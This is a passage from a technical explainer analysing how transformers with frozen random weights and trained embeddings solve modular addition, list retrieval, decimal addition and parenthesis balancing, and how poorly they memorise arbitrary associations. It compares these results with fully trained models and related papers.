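However, the two models also differ in the size of their GELU inputs. The initial weights have the same standard deviation in both, but a normalised vector has a length of 4 at width 16 and 32 at width 1,024, so the inputs are eight times smaller at width 16. The GELU's quadratic term is about 3% as large as its linear term in the narrow model, compared with 26% in the wide one. This makes the narrow frozen network almost linear, and a linear network cannot perform modular addition. This choice of scale could explain some of the gap between 1.3% and 100%, and a test with larger random weights at width 16 could check this.

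These estimates simplify the real model, which has two layers and mixes every circle into every neuron. Most neurons in the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied responded almost entirely to a single frequency, but a random neuron responds to all the frequencies, so the unembedding has to cancel the unwanted combinations.

Methods with no trained internals give more direct evidence that a generic nonlinearity is enough. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) tested kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed similarity function. With unstructured inputs and a modulus of 61, these machines fitted all their training pairs but had close to zero test accuracy, much like the random transformer when only its unembedding is trained. They learned modular arithmetic easily once the inputs passed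 through a random circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

A circulant matrix encodes every number as the same random pattern, shifted by a different amount. The pattern has no information about addition, but the shifts place the numbers in cyclic order. The similarity function was equally generic, and one version squared a weighted product of the two inputs. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), the encoding also affected when a feed-forward network generalised. It did so as soon as it had memorised the training pairs if its inputs were already sines and cosines, but much later if they were unstructured.

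For modular addition, these results favour the explanation that the trained embedding supplies the structure of the problem and the random layers supply ordinary nonlinear features. They do not rule out subspace selection, since training still has to align the circles with directions in which the frozen layers work well. But if nearly any random draw of the weights contains enough such directions, calling them an existing circuit for addition overstates what the random weights contribute.

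### Clock or Pizza?

Zhong and Andreas also tried to identify which known algorithm the random transformer uses. Two candidates are the Clock and the Pizza, which both represent numbers as points on circles.

The Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues first described, adds the two angles directly by multiplying coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

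A similar formula gives the sine. Attention can perform this multiplication because it multiplies a value from one token by a weight that depends on another token. The resulting score for an answer *c* is cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), with no factor that depends on the distance between *a* and *b*.

The Pizza first averages the two vectors, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so identifying the answer amounts to finding the right slice. Its next step is to double the angle, as in the derivation above, but ReLU networks can use absolute values instead of squares:

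$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The score is then approximately |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*). Zhong and colleagues found that, in a network with constant attention, this formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

They introduced two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures whether changes to the two input embeddings affect a score in the same way. If *Q* is the score for *c* given *a* and *b*, and *S* is a sample of such triples, it is the average cosine similarity between two gradients:

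$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

A Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each are identical and the metric equals 1. For an ideal Clock with one circle, the similarity between the gradients is cos *w*(*a*−*b*), which averages to zero over all pairs.

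Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Let *L* be the table of correct-answer scores for all pairs. The metric divides the average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference *d* by the standard deviation among all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

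In an ideal Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same score, so *q* is 0. In a Clock, the difference hardly affects the score, so *q* is high. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock.

| Model | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza (constant attention) | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Pizza (width 1,024, ordinary attention) | 0.995 | 0.156 |
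| Clock (ordinary attention) | 0.334 | 0.85 |
| Random transformer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Zhong and Andreas describe the random transformer's values as "consistent with a Clock-like solution". Its distance irrelevance of 0.88 supports this, since it is close to the reference Clock's 0.85. Its gradient symmetricity, also 0.88, fits less well. It is below the 0.98 that the 2023 paper used as a cut-off for the Pizza, but much closer to the Pizza's value than to the Clock's 0.334. In that paper, most networks with circular embeddings had either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance. Neither is low in the random transformer, so the evidence is mixed.

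One possible explanation is a hybrid of the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some circles in a network could work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Frozen layers could produce a similar mix, because the residual connection gives the MLP *b* separately, as well as the average. The MLP's quadratic features then include the products of the coordinates of *a* and *b* that the Clock needs, even if attention does no multiplying.

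Noise could also raise the distance irrelevance. If the correct scores vary by similar amounts at each distance, a value of 0.88 means that distance explains only about 23% of their variance. That would happen in a Clock, but it could also happen in a Pizza with many circles, where the effects of distance partly cancel and the leftover products from the random neurons add other variation.

Later work casts doubt on the metrics. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four types and found that neither metric always separated transformers with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. Both kinds of transformer mostly formed the same disc of summed vectors in their first layer, and the researchers conclude that the pure Clock does not occur naturally.

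In their analysis, the metrics mainly indicate whether a neuron responds to *a* and *b* with the same phase. Networks that add the embeddings before the MLP have high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, while networks that concatenate them have the reverse. The random transformer does not fit this pattern either, because both of its values are high. The reference networks also differ from it in other ways, including modulus, depth and their lack of layer normalisation.

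Removing all but one circle from the random transformer's embedding would be a more direct test. A Pizza with a single circle fails when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other, while a Clock's accuracy does not depend on the distance between them.

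## Retrieval with random attention weights

Modular addition requires little selectivity from attention, because an even average of two vectors is already proportional to their sum. Looking up an item in a list, by contrast, requires the last position to receive one particular value out of as many as 30, and the right value changes with every input. A random transformer can do this only if its frozen query and key matrices can single out one position.

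### The task and the results

The running example "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", with the answer 2, comes from the needle-in-a-haystack task of Zhong and Andreas, who call the letters markers and the numbers values. Each input has 1 to 30 marker-value pairs, with every number of pairs equally likely. Its markers are all different and come from a set of 31. Each value is a random number from 1 to 127, so values can repeat.

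A network cannot solve this by memorising inputs. There are about 30 million different inputs with just two pairs, but only about a thirtieth of the ten million training sequences have two pairs.

| Model | Width | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Random transformer | 16 | 7.5% |
| Fully trained transformer | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Fully trained transformer | 16 | 12.0% |
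| Fully trained LSTM | 1,024 | 99.5% |

The low scores need a baseline, because a network can get some answers right without matching any markers. A network that ignores the query and always gives the most frequent value in the list would be right every time when there is one pair, about half the time when there are two, and about 7% of the time when there are 30. Its average over all lengths would be about 17%. Picking one of the listed values at random would average about 14%. (Both averages follow from the task's settings and are not in the paper.) Neither narrow transformer reaches 14%, so there is no sign that either learned to look anything up.

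The task does not strictly require attention, since the LSTM has none. But all of the LSTM's weights were trainable, so its score doesn't show what a random LSTM could do.

### What the attention maps show

Zhong and Andreas published attention maps from one random transformer of width 1,024 processing the example above. In the first layer, each value attends to its own marker, so the 2 attends to the b before it. In the second layer, the final b attends to the 2. These are the two steps of an induction head, and the maps resemble earlier ones from fully trained networks.

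Attention probably performs most of the retrieval. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer trained on a similar task, in which pairs of items and labels are followed by a query. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and its MLPs were removed because the task did not need them.

In a random transformer, the first step leaves a scrambled copy of b at the position of the 2, because attention multiplies b's vector by the frozen value matrix and then by the frozen output matrix. The second layer's key matrix scrambles it again. For the final b to attend to the 2, its query has to match the resulting vector.

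The task makes this easier by giving the marker b two token numbers, 129 in the list and 159 as the query, so the embedding table has a separate vector for each role. Training can choose the vector for 159 to suit whatever the frozen layers produce for 129. In ordinary text, a repeated word has the same token number both times, so one vector would have to work in both roles.

### How frozen matrices can produce sharp attention

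The query and key matrices never change, so the sharp patterns in the attention maps must come from the vectors those matrices multiply. The following estimate, which is not in the paper, uses the published initialisation to calculate how much those vectors can change the attention scores.

The paper does not state the size of the attention heads, so the estimate assumes 64 entries. Standard GPT-2 has 12 heads of that size at a width of 768, according to Modular's GPT-2 tutorial *Multi-head attention*. Zhong and Andreas used a width of 1,024, which is not divisible by 12, so they must have used a different number of heads. Sixteen would keep the size at 64.

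Let *x* be the normalised vector at the position that is looking, and *y* the normalised vector at a position it might attend to. The score is

$$s = \frac{(W_Q\,x)\cdot(W_K\,y)}{\sqrt{64}}$$

Vectors with no special relation to the matrices give queries and keys with entries of about 0.64 in magnitude. Each query or key has 64 entries, so its length is about 0.64 × 8 = 5.1, but the typical score is only about 0.4 because an unrelated query and key are nearly perpendicular.

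Now let training choose *x*. The query matrix reduces 1,024 entries to 64, so there are only 64 independent directions to which it responds, and a generic vector has just one sixteenth of its squared length in them. If *x* lies entirely within those directions, the query is about four times as long, or 20.5. Training can also choose the mixture of directions so that the query points the same way as one particular key. Even if that key comes from a generic vector, the score becomes

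$$\frac{20.5 \times 5.1}{8} \approx 13$$

If *y* fits the key matrix equally well, the key is also four times as long:

$$\frac{20.5 \times 20.5}{8} \approx 52$$

The longest input has 61 tokens. The last column below shows how much attention the final position would give one position with the stated score if the other 60 positions scored about zero.

| Vector that is looking | Vector to be found | Score | Attention weight |
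|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Generic | about 0.4 | 2.4% |
| Fitted to the matrices | Generic | about 13 | over 99.9% |
| Fitted to the matrices | Fitted to the matrices | about 52 | practically 100% |

The value of 52 is an average over the 64 directions, which range from about 35 to about 70. Larger heads would lower these figures, and with a single head of 1,024 entries the strongest direction would give about 34. The scores of 0.4 and 13 are the same for every head size, so the conclusion does not depend on assuming a head size of 64.

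The middle row matters most for the second layer. Training has little direct control over the scrambled copy of b at the position of the 2, but it has a lot of control over the embedding of the final b, and fitting that one vector is enough to produce sharp attention.

A single head also has 64 independent directions, enough in principle for each of the task's 31 markers to have its own. The first layer has to link at most 30 values to the positions just before them, and the trained position embeddings can provide those links in the same way.

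In practice no vector can serve only for matching. The vector for the 2 also has to encode that the answer is 2, and every vector includes a position embedding. But a score of 7 would be enough to give one position 95% of the attention in the longest input. To reach that score, two vectors that fit the matrices each need only about a seventh of their squared length in the matching direction. The rest of each vector changes the scores only slightly, since its parts are mostly generic with respect to the matrices.

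Scores of about this size are enough for heads in trained language models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined induction heads in six diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. It split each attention score into contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution from matching neighbouring tokens reached between 2.7 and 8.3, depending on the head, and every other contribution stayed below 2.4. Frozen matrices at a width of 1,024 can easily produce scores that large, given suitable inputs.

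The frozen heads' ability to retrieve is not visible in the random matrices themselves. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) classifies heads by multiplying their query and key matrices and measuring how unevenly the product responds to different directions. A few dominant directions suggest that a head searches the whole context for relevant content, while an even response suggests that it mainly attends to recent tokens and a few "sink" tokens. In the random product, the strongest direction is only about twice as strong as the weakest, so a frozen head would look unsuited to retrieval by this criterion. Zhong and Andreas similarly argue that researchers may learn only a limited amount from weight matrices without studying how the network behaves on its actual data.

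### Why a width of 16 is not enough

The same calculation gives a reason why the narrow random transformer fails. Normalised vectors have a length of only 4 at this width, so generic scores are about 0.006, and even two perfectly fitted vectors reach only about 0.1, whatever the head size. With scores between −0.1 and 0.1, no position can get more than about 1.2 times the weight of another. Attention therefore stays almost even for every embedding and cannot pick out the 2.

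Larger random weights would remove this obstacle but might not be enough. Full training at a width of 16 nearly solved modular addition but reached only 12.0% on retrieval, even though the fully trained network could make its attention as sharp as it needed. A vector with 16 entries has little room for 31 markers and 127 values. Training for longer than 10,000 steps might have helped the network.

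### Which trained parts the network needs

Zhong and Andreas also trained only some of the embedding and unembedding tables. The table below compares these runs with a baseline that has no ordinary attention.

| Variant | Width | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All embeddings and the unembedding trained | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Token and position embeddings only | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Token embedding and unembedding only | 1,024 | 98.5% |
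| Unembedding only | 1,024 | 17.7% |
| Prefix sum instead of attention | 512 | 17.67% |

With only the unembedding trained, the network scores 17.7%, barely above the 17% from always choosing the most frequent value. The estimate of the attention scores explains why. Random embeddings are generic, so attention remains nearly even and the final position receives a blend of the whole input. A readout can learn to detect which values are in the blend and which occurs most, but it can hardly recover which marker each value belonged to.

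The prefix-sum baseline, which Zhong and Andreas call a linearised transformer, fixes the attention pattern by design. It has no queries, keys or softmax, and each position receives the sum of the value vectors at its own and all earlier positions. They used it to check that their tasks were not too easy, and they do not say whether they trained its internals. It scored 17.67%, almost the same as the network with only a trained unembedding. Both scores are about what counting values would achieve.

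Retrieval therefore seems to need attention that responds to the input, although the attention weights can stay random. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast on a similar task in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*. Their model reached 97.01% accuracy when they froze the query and key matrices, but 11.24% when they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random one.

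Training only the embeddings is enough to reach 100% accuracy on retrieval, even though the unembedding stays random. The same procedure got only 1.2% of the test pairs right on modular addition, probably because the frozen layers there have to compute a sum that is usually not among the inputs. In retrieval, the answer is one of the input tokens, so training can give the token 2 a vector that, after passing through the frozen layers, points in the unembedding's random direction for 2. It can do this separately for each of the 127 values, so the vectors need no pattern connecting them.

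The score of 98.5% with random position embeddings is harder to explain. Each value position needs information about the marker just before it, and random position vectors do not reliably favour the previous position. The network may not need to attend only to that position in the first step. Suppose each value position takes an even average of all the markers so far. In the example, the position of the 1 then contains no b, while the positions of the 2, 3 and 4 are a half, a third and a quarter b. If the final b attends to the position with the largest share of b, it still retrieves the 2.

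This method becomes fragile in long lists. The 29th marker makes up 1/29 of the average at its own value and 1/30 at the next one, and the second layer would have to distinguish these two fractions. Random differences between the position vectors might help, and the small loss of accuracy would be consistent with a method that sometimes fails. The published maps show the sharper method, but they come from a single model and do not show how the network works when its position embeddings are random.

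### An induction head in the random weights?

These results indicate that most of the learning happens in the embeddings. Before training, nothing in the frozen matrices connects token 159 with token 129. The embedding makes that connection, and the frozen layers provide a general operation that compares vectors and copies from the position with the best match. The median of 100% over ten random initialisations suggests that the network does not depend on an unusually lucky initialisation.

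An induction head therefore already existed in the random weights only in a weak sense. For almost any draw of the matrices, some inputs should make them behave like one, and training has to find those inputs. This is closer to the idea of the embedding as a program, which Liu and colleagues develop in theory and test on multi-hop reasoning, where one lookup leads to the next.

Subspace selection, Zhong and Andreas's preferred explanation, fits this task less well than it fits modular addition. At a width of 1,024, they measured the share of variance in the hidden vectors explained by the ten largest principal components.

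| Stage | Random transformer | Fully trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 31.3% | 35.5% |
| After the first layer | 30.0% | 83.5% |
| After the second layer | 21.5% | 47.7% |

If the variance were spread evenly over all 1,024 directions, ten of them would hold about 1%, so the random transformer's activity is somewhat concentrated. It is less concentrated than the fully trained model's at every stage, and much less so after the first layer. At a width of 512, the random transformer's embedding is more concentrated than the trained model's (51.3% compared with 31.4%), but its hidden vectors after each layer are again less concentrated. A network that gives each of 31 markers its own direction would need more than ten directions, so it is not surprising that ten hold a low share of the variance. Full training can apparently compress the same task into fewer directions.

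The evidence for the two-step mechanism is limited. Zhong and Andreas show attention maps but report no causal intervention on the heads in them. An attention map shows where a head attends, but not what it copies or whether the copy affects the answer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that produced them, found that a measure based only on the matching pattern worked worse than one that also included what the head writes.

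A simple intervention would be to force the second-layer head to attend evenly. This should bring accuracy down towards 17% if the network depends on that head alone, though other heads may do the same thing in parallel. A more specific test would change what the first layer copies. In the example, the position of the 2 normally receives a scrambled b. If researchers replaced it with a scrambled c and put the scrambled b at the position of the 3, the final b should retrieve the 3 instead of the 2.

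## Decimal addition and parenthesis balancing

The random transformer of Zhong and Andreas also scored 100% on their other two algorithmic tasks, adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. The addition score is more informative, because models with nearly even attention get only about a quarter of the output right on that task. On parentheses, a model with no selective attention comes within three points of a perfect score.

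| Model | Width | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random transformer | 16 | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Fully trained transformer | 1,024 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| Fully trained transformer | 16 | 67.5% | 100.0% |
| Fully trained LSTM | 1,024 | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| Prefix sum instead of attention | 512 | 26.39% | 97.32% |
| Only the unembedding trained | 1,024 | 27.3% | 92.3% |
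| Only the token and position embeddings trained | 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Only the token embedding and unembedding trained | 1,024 | 48.5% | 100.0% |

### An addition with a carry

Both numbers in the addition task have exactly ten digits, and the network reads and writes all numbers in reverse, starting with the units. In a two-digit version, the input for 48 + 75 = 123 is "8 4 + 5 7 =", and the correct output is "3 2 1" followed by an end marker.

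Reversing the digits matters because carries start at the units. To write the hundreds digit of 48 + 75 = 123 first, the network would have to work out every carry before producing any output. In reverse, it begins with 8 + 5 = 13 and writes 3. The next digit comes from 4 + 7 plus the carry, which the network can recover from what it has already written. A column produces a carry exactly when its output digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. Here 3 is smaller than 13, so the second column is 4 + 7 + 1 = 12 and the network writes 2. Since 2 is smaller than 4 + 7, there is another carry, and the last digit is 1.

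If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the input digits and $c_i$ the output digits, counted from the units, the rule is

$$c_i = \left(a_i + b_i + [\,c_{i-1} < a_{i-1} + b_{i-1}\,]\right) \bmod 10$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise (there is no carry into the first column). Each output digit therefore depends on at most five other digits.

There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so the network cannot have memorised whole sums from ten million training examples. But a single column has at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. Most of these occur hundreds of thousands of times in training, so a new test problem consists of familiar columns in a new arrangement.

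This may also explain why decimal addition works when only the embeddings are trained, although the same procedure failed on modular addition. The random unembedding needs to distinguish only ten digits and an end marker. Training covers every column the network will be given, so the network doesn't need a regular geometric pattern that extends to unseen pairs.

### Why the positions have to be trained

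The harder part of decimal addition is finding the right digits to add. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) divides the task into identifying those digits and adding them with the carry, and attributes the difficulty of generalising mainly to the first step. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) likewise describes tracking each digit's place in its number as harder than the addition itself.

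In the ten-digit task, the first number takes up positions 1 to 10, the plus sign position 11, the second number positions 12 to 21, and the equals sign position 22. The network writes the first output digit from position 22 using the digits at positions 1 and 12, and the second from position 23 using those at positions 2 and 13, so the digits to add are always 21 and 10 places back. To work out the carry, it also needs the digits 22 and 11 places back and the previous output digit, which is the token it is currently processing.

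The digits don't help with this search, because the same digit usually occurs several times. In the lookup task, the markers identify the right place, which is why freezing the position embeddings lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, whereas in decimal addition it lowered accuracy by 51.5. When the position vectors are random, nothing makes the frozen query and key matrices favour the position 21 places back. Training the vectors can make the matrices favour it, and attention can then average the two digits, which gives a value proportional to their sum.

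Three of the weakest results fit this account. The prefix-sum model scored 26.39%, the model with only a trained unembedding scored 27.3%, and the random transformer of width 16 scored 26.6%. In all three models, attention is fixed or nearly even, as it was on the lookup task.

These scores probably count each output token separately, although Zhong and Andreas do not specify how they score multi-token answers. Guessing would then score about 19% by getting right one in ten of the first ten digits, the final 1 in the 60% of sums that have eleven digits, and the end marker after that 1. If only complete answers counted, guessing would score almost zero, and it would be strange for three such different models to score nearly the same. If each token counts separately, the LSTM's 53.0% means that it got about half of the output tokens right, not half of the sums.

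An LSTM has to carry all twenty digits in its internal state, whereas a transformer can look back at them. The comparison therefore supports the authors' view that the transformer architecture helps embedding-only training succeed. However, the LSTM's low score may partly reflect how it was trained, so it should not be read as the best an LSTM could do.

### How far counting goes on parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if its running balance, which is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones, never becomes negative and ends at zero.

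| String | Running balance | Equal counts? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| (()(() | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | No | No |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | No |

A network that only compares the two counts gets the first two strings right and the third wrong. Its overall accuracy depends on how often strings like the third occur.

Zhong and Andreas tried to make the task difficult by how they generated the strings, which had at most 60 symbols. They started with a balanced string two-thirds of the time and a random one otherwise. They then swapped some pairs of symbols with probability one half and, separately, flipped some symbols with probability one half. Swapping symbols in a balanced string can break the balance while keeping the counts equal, so counting alone misses the error. But many swaps exchange two identical symbols or otherwise leave the string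 balanced. Flipping an odd number of symbols in a balanced string always makes the counts unequal, which counting detects. A rough estimate from this procedure, assuming one or two changes at a time, is that counting alone would get about 90% of the answers right.

Training only the unembedding reaches 92.3%, about what counting symbols would achieve. As on the lookup task, the readout can use the blend at the last position to compare how common the symbols are. The narrow random transformer's 87.3% is similar, so it is little evidence of more elaborate computation.

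The prefix-sum model scored 97.32%, probably because two layers of sums can do more than compare the total numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The first layer can calculate the running balance at every position, the MLP can mark positions where the balance is negative, and the second layer can add up the marks. None of these steps requires attention to select particular positions. A random transformer's attention is close to an even average before training, so its frozen layers already provide most of what this procedure needs.

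The random transformer's perfect score shows that it also handles the misordered strings in the test set. Accuracy is still 100% when the position embeddings are frozen and training adjusts only four token vectors and four rows of the unembedding, which together make up 8,192 of the model's 25 million parameters. But generic averaging and a simple nonlinearity nearly solve parenthesis balancing, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence of an algorithm than a perfect score on addition.

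The random transformer's lead over the fully trained one means even less. Full training reached 100% at a width of 16, so the 92.3% at a width of 1,024 is not a limit of fully trained transformers. The wide model could also represent any solution the random transformer found, since all its weights are adjustable. Zhong and Andreas attribute the result to "imperfect hyperparameter choices". Liu and colleagues, using the same method of generating strings, also saw full training fall short in models with layer normalisation. The score equals that of the model with only a trained unembedding, so the fully trained model may have learned to count and then stopped improving.

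### Solutions built by hand

To explain why frozen layers can do these tasks, Zhong and Andreas introduce intermediate complexity, the smallest internal width at which a given type of network can solve a task. They construct two-layer transformers by hand to show that this width is a small constant for both parenthesis balancing and decimal addition.

Their construction for parentheses first gives each opening parenthesis the value 1 and each closing one the value −1. Even attention over the first *i* symbols then produces $x_i/i$, where $x_i$ is the running balance. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position with the lowest value of $x_i/i$, with ties going to the later position. The attention score for position *i*, before the softmax, is

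$$T\left(-\frac{x_i}{i} + \epsilon\, i\right)$$

The large number *T* makes attention sharp, and the small number ε breaks ties. The string is balanced if the last position attends to itself and its value is zero.

For `(())()`, the averages are 1, 1, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. Positions 4 and 6 tie for the lowest, and the tie goes to the later one. Its value is zero, so the string is balanced. For `())(()`, the averages are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The lowest is at position 3, which is not the last, so the string is unbalanced. For `(()(()`, positions 3 and 6 tie for the lowest, and the tie again goes to the last position. Its value is 1/3, so the string fails the second check.

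*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives another construction for the same task. This construction also starts by computing the running balance with even attention. The paper adds that fully trained transformers learn to simulate this counting procedure in practice.

The construction for addition does not use the carry rule above. For each column *i*, it treats the digits up to that column as a decimal number:

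$$x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} a_j 10^{\,j-i}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} b_j 10^{\,j-i}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} c_j 10^{\,j-i}$$

The next output digit is then $c_i = (x_i + y_i - z_i) \bmod 10$. In the second column of 48 + 75, *x* is 4.8, *y* is 7.5 and *z* is 0.3, because the network has already output a 3. So *x* + *y* − *z* is 12.0, which gives the digit 2. Adding the lower digits as decimals includes the carry automatically, and subtracting *z* removes the remaining fraction.

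The first layer computes these values with two attention heads. One averages the digits evenly, and the other gives slightly more weight to the higher digits, in proportion to powers of ten. The difference between the two heads' outputs gives *x*, *y* and *z*, up to known factors. The second layer gathers the three values at the position where the next digit is output. Since $x_i + y_i - z_i$ is always a whole number from 0 to 19, the last MLP only has to handle 20 cases.

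These constructions prove that small solutions exist but not that training finds them, and there are reasons to think the random transformer solves the tasks differently.

In the parenthesis construction, ε has to be below about 1/900 for strings of 60 symbols. Otherwise the advantage of being last could outweigh a brief negative balance near the middle. With ε that small, *T* must be above 300 to give the last position of a balanced string ending in "()()" even twice the weight of the position two places earlier. The scores of the first and last positions then differ by more than 300. By the earlier estimate for the lookup task, the frozen matrices at a width of 1,024 only produce scores between about −70 and 70. The random transformer therefore cannot follow the construction literally, though it could use a less demanding variant.

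The addition construction needs position vectors that contain 10 to the power *i*, which is ten billion for the tenth digit, next to an entry of 1. It does not account for layer normalisation, which would shrink the smaller entry almost to zero. Zhong and Andreas call the construction "quite crude".

Measurements of the hidden vectors are compatible with solutions that use few dimensions, but they do not identify the algorithm. After the first layer, ten directions account for 72.7% of the random transformer's variance on addition and 85.8% on parentheses, compared with 87.0% and 99.4% in the fully trained transformer. Some of the concentration on parentheses is expected, because a vocabulary of four tokens can contribute at most four independent token vectors.

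Small solutions are also not always easy to find. At a width of 16, full training reached only 67.5% accuracy on addition, and the random transformer did little better than models that spread their attention evenly.

### Longer inputs

Testing a network on longer inputs than it saw in training can help distinguish a general procedure from a fit to the training data. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) found that LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler type of recurrent network, performed almost equally well on balanced parentheses at the training lengths. On longer and deeper strings, the LSTMs stayed at or very near 100%, while the GRUs did not generalise well.

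Zhong and Andreas report tests only on examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so every addition has ten-digit numbers and no string of parentheses has more than 60 symbols.

A random transformer would probably fail on eleven-digit numbers, because the digits to add would be 23 and 11 places back instead of 21 and 10, and some of the positions would have vectors that training never used. This failure would reveal little about the effect of freezing the internals, since fully trained transformers have the same problem. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), models trained on numbers of up to five digits failed on longer ones if they had a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. The paper's explanation is that such a model has to learn the rules of addition again for every position. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*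 (2024), in a survey of earlier work, reports no length generalisation for this type of position embedding even with reversed digits.

Parentheses would make a better test, since counting works the same way at any length, but fully trained transformers don't reliably learn it. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers on strings of up to 32 pairs of parentheses and tested them on up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five runs each. Only one run succeeded at every length, and its model used no position encoding. Their models had to predict which symbols could come next at each point, which is a somewhat different task from judging the whole string. On a related task with limited nesting depth, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) also found that models that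 did well at the training lengths were far from optimal on strings about 16 times as long.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude more generally that training may be unable to find a solution even when one can be built by hand. In another example, small transformers learned binary addition, with the highest digit written first, only for short numbers and did not extend it to longer ones.

The random transformer with frozen position embeddings is the most suitable one for a length test. It solves the parenthesis task perfectly, and its 80 position embeddings are enough for strings of up to 78 symbols plus the question mark and the answer. Training does not change these embeddings, so later positions are not at the disadvantage they would have if the embeddings were trained. Every test string should have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so that the model cannot score well by counting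 alone.

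## Memorisation, story writing and imitating other transformers

In each of the four algorithmic tasks, a short rule determines every answer. Zhong and Andreas also tried three tasks without a short rule: memorising arbitrary associations, writing simple stories, and copying the output of another random network. Random transformers did much worse than fully trained ones on all three. Zhong and Andreas base much of their case for subspace selection on these failures.

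### Memorising random associations

Each input in the memorisation task is a pair of integers, and the correct output is a third integer chosen at random. Each integer has 512 possible values, so there are 512² = 262,144 pairs. Because the answers are random, there is no separate test set, and the score is the share of training pairs that the network gets right. Specifying one of 512 answers takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the full set of answers contains 262,144 × 9 = 2,359,296 bits.

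Zhong and Andreas used two-layer models with a width of 128.

| | Random transformer | Fully trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Associations correct | 4.53% | 80.54% |
| Bits memorised | 106,876 | 1,900,177 |
| Trained parameters | 262,784 | 659,584 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 0.41 | 2.88 |

The number of bits memorised is the accuracy times the size of the table in bits. For the random transformer, this is 0.0453 × 2,359,296 = 106,876 bits, or 0.41 bits for each of its 262,784 trained parameters. Its accuracy of 4.53% is above the 0.2% expected from guessing, and means it learned about 11,900 associations. The fully trained model learned about 211,000.

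Having fewer trained parameters explains only part of the gap. If the random transformer had stored 2.88 bits in each of its trained parameters, it would have memorised about 757,000 bits and scored 32%. It scored only 4.5%, so it also stored fewer bits in each one. Longer training would probably not have helped, because both models' accuracy had levelled off.

The fully trained model's figure is in line with other estimates. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the capacity of language models at 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits for models in the GPT family. To memorise the whole table, the fully trained model would have needed to store 3.58 bits per parameter, which is close to the higher estimate. The random transformer has almost exactly one trained parameter per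 association and would have needed to store 9 bits in each, so a perfect score was not realistic at this width.

The low efficiency probably comes from where the trained parameters are. The vector for the integer 7 in first place is used in 512 associations, so adjusting it to correct one also changes the other 511. Full training can also adjust the MLPs so that particular neurons respond to particular combinations of integers. When Dong and colleagues ran the same kind of test with only part of the internals frozen, freezing the MLPs lowered accuracy much more than freezing the query and key matrices.

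The figure of 0.41 may be somewhat too low, because the score counts only correct answers. A network that narrowed every answer to ten equally likely candidates would get about 10% right and score 0.9 bits per association, although it would store about 5.7. The result is also hard to compare with those on the algorithmic tasks, because the width here was 128 rather than 1,024. A random transformer of width 1,024 would have about eight trained parameters per association and would presumably memorise much more of the table.

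Unlike the other tasks, memorisation depends on associations that did not exist until the researchers generated them, so no circuit in the random weights could have contained them. The network has to store them in the trained tables. Zhong and Andreas conclude that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge, but the score of 4.53% suggests that they store it poorly when the internals are frozen.

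### Writing stories

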